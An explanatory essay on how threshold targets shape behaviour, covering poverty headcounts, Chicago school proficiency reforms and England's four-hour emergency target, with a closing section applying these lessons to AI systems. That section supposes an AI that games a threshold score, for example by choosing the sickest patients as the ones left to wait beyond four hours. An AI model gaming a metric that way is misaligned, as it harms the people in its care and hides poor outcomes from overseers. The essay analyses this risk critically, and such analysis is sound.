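The simplest measure of poverty is the headcount, the number or share of people with incomes below a poverty line. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, ask how a government should spend a fixed budget to reduce a given poverty measure as much as possible. They assume the government knows everyone's income and can pay any amount to any poor person, so the results don't depend on mistakes about who is poor.

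Suppose the poverty line is £100 a week. In a town of ten people, five are poor, with weekly incomes of £20, £40, £70, £85 and £95, and the government has £50 a week to spend. Raising the three least poor to the line costs £30 + £15 + £5 = £50 and cuts the number of poor people from five to two, but the people on £20 and £40 get nothing. The same money could instead raise those two to £55 each, but the number of poor people would stay at five.

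Other measures also account for how far people fall below the poverty line. A common family of measures takes each poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the line, raises it to the power α, and averages the results over the whole population. Setting α = 0 gives the headcount, and α = 1 gives the poverty gap, which depends only on the total shortfall. With α = 2, larger shortfalls count more than proportionally.

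| Use of the £50 | Incomes afterwards (£) | People below the line | Poverty gap (α = 1) | Squared measure (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 40, 70, 85, 95 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.112 |
| Lift those nearest the line | 20, 40, 100, 100, 100 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.100 |
| Raise the poorest | 55, 55, 70, 85, 95 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.052 |

Minimising the squared measure favours the poorest because an extra pound reduces it more when the shortfall is large. A pound reduces the squared shortfall of someone £80 short by 80² − 79² = 159, but that of someone £5 short by only 5² − 4² = 9. Bourguignon and Fields prove a general result for shortfalls raised to the power α. When α is below 1, the best policy starts with the richest of the poor. When α is above 1, it starts with the poorest and raises them to a common level. When α is exactly 1, every way of spending the money does equally well, provided that nobody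 ends up above the line.

Part of a poverty budget can do nothing to reduce the headcount. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives an example with a poverty line of $1,100 and a budget of $1,000. The first $400 lifts two people to the line. The remaining $600 can't lift either of the other two poor people that far, so an official who cares only about the headcount has no incentive to spend it.

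Some measures reward both helping the poorest and lifting people over the poverty line. The economist Amartya Sen combined the headcount, the average shortfall and the inequality among the poor into a single index. In one of Bourguignon and Fields's examples, the line is $20 and ten people in a population of 100 are poor. One has an income of $0.10, eight have $10 each and one has $19.90. The government has $10.10 to spend. Spending it all on the poorest person reduces the Sen index from 0.0589 to 0.0494, and lifting as many people as possible over the line reduces it to 0.0493. The best policy spends $0.10 on the person just below the line and nearly all the rest on the poorest person, which reduces the index to 0.0450.

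These results concern incentives and don't show what any government has done. They also assume that somebody is trying to minimise the measure, but officials who only publish it may not be. Schools provide better evidence of how people respond.

### Proficiency targets in Chicago

The No Child Left Behind Act, an American federal law that took effect in 2002, judged schools largely by how many pupils reached a "proficient" score in reading and mathematics. Chicago had introduced similar reforms in 1996. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines how each reform affected pupils of different abilities. It compares the scores of pupils tested after the reform with those of similar pupils tested before it.

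Both reforms led to noteworthy gains in reading and mathematics for pupils in the middle of the ability range, but the weakest pupils did not gain. This is the expected result of a headcount target if teachers have limited time and pupils in the middle can reach the pass mark but those at the bottom cannot.

The difficulty of the pass mark also varied between grades and years, and Neal and Schanzenbach argue that teachers give more attention to pupils near the current mark. The variation strengthens their explanation, because there is no reason to expect gains from generally better teaching to shift with the mark. The same pattern appeared after two separate reforms, which also makes coincidence less likely. Findings elsewhere are mixed on which pupils gain from such systems, perhaps because the tests and the difficulty of the standards differ.

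The finding that the weakest pupils didn't gain doesn't show that they lost. If they stayed where they were while others improved, the reforms raised total achievement and were not self-defeating in the way policy D is. But the reforms distributed the gains badly, which matters a lot for a law meant to leave no child behind. Higher scores also may not have meant more learning, since schools had a reason to teach to the tests by which the government judged them.

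C-SAIL, an American research centre on school standards, recommends replacing the single pass mark with an index that has as many performance categories as possible, and giving pupils' growth more weight than their current level. With many categories, almost every pupil is close to some boundary, so a school earns credit for helping any of them. This resembles the move in poverty policy from counting poor people to measuring how far they fall below the poverty line. The index spreads the incentive to help more evenly across pupils, but schools still have an incentive to teach to the test.

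### England's four-hour target

From December 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the requirement to 95 per cent in November 2010. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice the average $140 it received for treating an emergency patient. Managers who repeatedly missed the target risked losing their jobs.

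Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe the regime in the English health service as "targets and terror". They define gaming as hitting the target while missing the point, or letting performance fall where no target applies. A voter challenged the prime minister, Tony Blair, about one example during the 2005 election campaign. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours, so many practices refused to book appointments further ahead, and patients who wanted to see a doctor the following week had to wait and ring again.

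Bevan and Hood also warn about threshold effects. A target puts pressure on anyone who falls short, but gives anyone who exceeds it a reason to slip back to the required level, so performance clusters around the target. If a hospital reports that it met its target, the government can't tell whether care is good throughout or whether staff neglected something unmeasured, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or altered the figures.

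The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's work, judged that targets and terror undoubtedly worked in reducing waiting times, which fell "sharply and steadily" in England. This does not show whether patients were better off.

### What happened just before four hours

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. A graph of how long patients stayed has a very large spike just before four hours, which does not appear in data from a large American hospital.

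Some of the spike could have come from false recording. If staff had changed the times by hand, certain final digits would probably appear too often. The researchers used this test to estimate that less than 1 per cent of records were wrong. The test can't detect manipulation that involves no false times, such as keeping patients outside the department, which would have shortened their recorded stay because the clock started when they entered.

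The researchers had no records from before the target and no exempt English hospitals, so they used a bunching estimator to estimate how long patients would have stayed without the target. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of patients leaving before three hours or after six hours and forty minutes, and used it to fill in the range between. They chose the upper end of that range so that the extra departures before four hours matched the missing departures after four hours.

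The table gives the main results. The rows on admissions, tests, costs and deaths concern patients who left in the fourth hour.

| Outcome | Change due to the target | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the department, all patients | −7 minutes | −4% |
| Time in the department, patients in the range they filled in | −21 minutes | −8% |
| Time in the department, patients moved from after four hours to before | −59 minutes | not given |
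| Chance of admission to a ward | +4.6 percentage points | +12.2% |
| Tests per patient | +0.1 | +4.6% |
| Cost of hospital care after admission, over 30 days | +$126 | +5% |
| Deaths within 30 days | −0.4 percentage points | −14% |
| Deaths within a year | not given | −3.1% |

The extra admissions look like gaming. They did not significantly increase the number of procedures or the length of hospital stays, so staff seem to have moved some patients to a ward mainly to meet the target. The government still paid the hospitals for these admissions.

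The fall in deaths is harder to establish, because the target changed which patients left in the fourth hour. Patients with longer stays tend to be more seriously ill, so moving some of them into that hour would raise its death rate even if the target had no effect on anyone's health. Suppose, using numbers invented to match the published result, that 1,000 patients would have left in the fourth hour without the target, and 24 of them would have died within 30 days. The target moves another 1,000 patients into that hour, of whom 34 would have died without it. If the target had no effect on health, we would expect 58 deaths among the 2,000 patients, or 2.9 per cent. If only 50 die, or 2.5 per cent, the target has reduced deaths by 0.4 percentage points, or about 14 per cent.

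The calculation assumes that the patients staff moved forward were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed longer than four hours. If staff had picked the healthier ones, fewer than 34 would have died anyway and the estimate would be too high. Gruber and colleagues tested this by comparing characteristics that the target couldn't change. The patients moved forward were about as old as expected and as likely to have come by ambulance. Slightly more of them were women than expected, and their score for past illness was 4 per cent higher. Since sicker patients are more likely to die, the higher illness score suggests that the estimate is, if anything, too low.

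Selection was also difficult in practice. A typical department had only three or four patients close to the limit at any time and about as many doctors on duty, so doctors seldom had to choose between patients.

### Whether shorter waits saved the lives

The target changed both waiting times and admissions, so either could explain the fall in deaths. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared groups of patients. Across 36 diagnoses, more serious conditions had larger reductions in waiting times and deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. When wards were crowded, the target caused fewer extra admissions but reduced waiting times and deaths by about as much as at other times. Most of the patients whose lives were saved had conditions known to benefit from fast treatment.

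This supports shorter waits as the explanation but doesn't prove it, since diagnoses differ in many other ways. A VoxEU column about the study acknowledges that these comparisons are not causal. The 2019 version compares an implied fall in deaths of 2.2 percentage points with an overall effect of "3-4 percentage points". Both figures are probably ten times too large, since the main result is 0.4 points and only about 3 per cent of these patients would have died without the target. The journal version, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same 21-minute reduction in waiting and 14 per cent fall in mortality.

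If the benefit lasts only a year, each year of life saved costs about $43,000. That is well below a common American benchmark of $100,000 and just above the British range of $28,000 to $42,000.

The study has two important limitations. Its comparison holds staffing, equipment and funding constant, so it estimates the effect of the incentive rather than of the whole policy, which also brought in systems that track every patient's wait in real time. The method also assumes that the target didn't affect the treatment or survival of patients who stayed well beyond four hours, so it couldn't detect whether staff neglected them. These patients are in the same position as the poorest people under a poverty headcount, because the hospital gains nothing on the target by hurrying them once they have missed the limit.

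That gap matters because very long waits seem to be the most dangerous. In *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, Black (2022) uses two years of complete English records to argue that waits much longer than four hours notably increase deaths among admitted patients, and he opposes a plan to abolish the target on that basis. This is good evidence that waiting matters, but it may support a measure that also counts how far each patient's wait exceeds four hours, since the existing target counts a five-hour wait and a fifteen-hour wait as the same failure.

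The researchers did find that doctors shifted some effort between patients. When more people in the department were close to four hours, new arrivals who were likely to need three to four hours waited longer, because doctors turned to the patients nearing the limit. New arrivals likely to leave within three hours did not wait longer. So there is little sign that hospitals slowed down quick cases to get late ones through on time, a practice that Bevan and Hood's argument about threshold effects might suggest.

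Western Australia introduced a four-hour rule in 2009, and other parts of Australia followed under a national target. According to Open Forum, a study of 16 hospitals found less crowding and better access to care, but didn't establish whether deaths within 30 days fell. Other Australian evidence associates time targets with fewer deaths in hospital. Together with the English estimate, this makes some benefit likely, but it doesn't confirm a reduction in deaths as large as 14 per cent.

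### Why the results differed

| Target | People closest to the threshold | Does the measured quantity itself help people? | Separate record of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty headcount | The least poor | Yes, income does | None, as the result is theoretical |
| Proficiency in Chicago | Pupils in the middle | Only partly, since scores also reflect test preparation | No, the gains are in test scores |
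| Four hours in England | Patients with serious or complicated conditions | Probably, since delay can kill | Yes, official death records |

A pupil's distance from the pass mark depends mostly on what the pupil already knows, so the weakest pupils are furthest away and need the most resources to reach it. Emergency patients, by contrast, all start at zero minutes, and those who reach the four-hour threshold tend to need the most care. Patients admitted to a ward spent an average of 223 minutes in the department, compared with 155 minutes for all patients, and those with the most serious diagnoses were the most likely to reach four hours without the target. The target therefore gave hospitals a reason to speed up treatment for many of the patients who had the most to gain from it.

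The hospital target also had the advantage that the quantity it measured, waiting time, affects health directly. A doctor who hurries only to avoid a fine still treats the patient sooner, whereas a teacher who drills a pupil in test technique may raise the score without teaching the pupil much else. The target did shorten waits, though wasteful admissions were a side effect of shortening them.

Of these two explanations, the position of the threshold probably matters more for the weakest people. The poverty headcount is based on money, which helps whoever receives it, yet minimising the headcount still leaves the poorest with nothing.

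The death records let researchers find out that the hospital target worked, though they don't explain why it did. Britain's statistics office recorded deaths independently of the hospitals' reports on waiting, so the researchers could check the target's effect on an outcome it didn't reward. With only the hospitals' reports, the spike before four hours and the unnecessary admissions would have made it look as if staff had met the target on paper at the patients' expense.

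### Carrying the findings over to AI systems

In the running example, the system can raise measured welfare without helping anyone. Suppose it maximises the number of people whose measured welfare reaches a set level.

| Level each person must reach | Number who reach it under A, B, C, D | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2, 2, 1, 2 | A, B or D (tied) |
| 6 | 0, 2, 1, 2 | B or D (tied) |
| 7 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | D |
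| 9 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | D |
| 10 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | C |

No threshold level makes B the sole winner. At 10, the system selects C and gives no weight to the second person, much as a poverty headcount gives no weight to the poorest. If coaching weren't possible, a level of 6 would select B. A survey score is therefore a riskier basis for a threshold than time spent in an emergency department, even if the designer chooses the level well.

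Hospital staff also care about more than the target. Gruber and colleagues rely on this when they argue that doctors would always treat a knife wound immediately, whatever the effect on other patients' waits. More generally, Bevan and Hood say that government by targets works if most people would behave honestly and the targets don't lead many of them to game the system, or if the targets cover nearly everything that matters. A system that maximises only the share of patients who leave within four hours has no other aim to restrain it unless its designer adds one.

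Such a system could also exploit the target more thoroughly. English doctors chose among the three or four patients in front of them, but a system that schedules care for a whole region could choose which patients make up the 5 per cent whom the target allows to wait for any length of time. It would reach 95 per cent with the least staff time by choosing the patients who need the most care, many of whom would be the sickest. The English results don't show that hospitals did this, but they are weak evidence about what a system with that ability would do.

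People sometimes game targets for reasons that an AI system may not share. Managers who expect next year's target to depend on this year's result have a reason to hold back. Bevan and Hood call this a ratchet effect. In the Soviet Union, for example, a wise factory director would exceed the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. A system that learns to maximise only this year's score has no such reason, although one that learns over many years of changing targets might also hold back.
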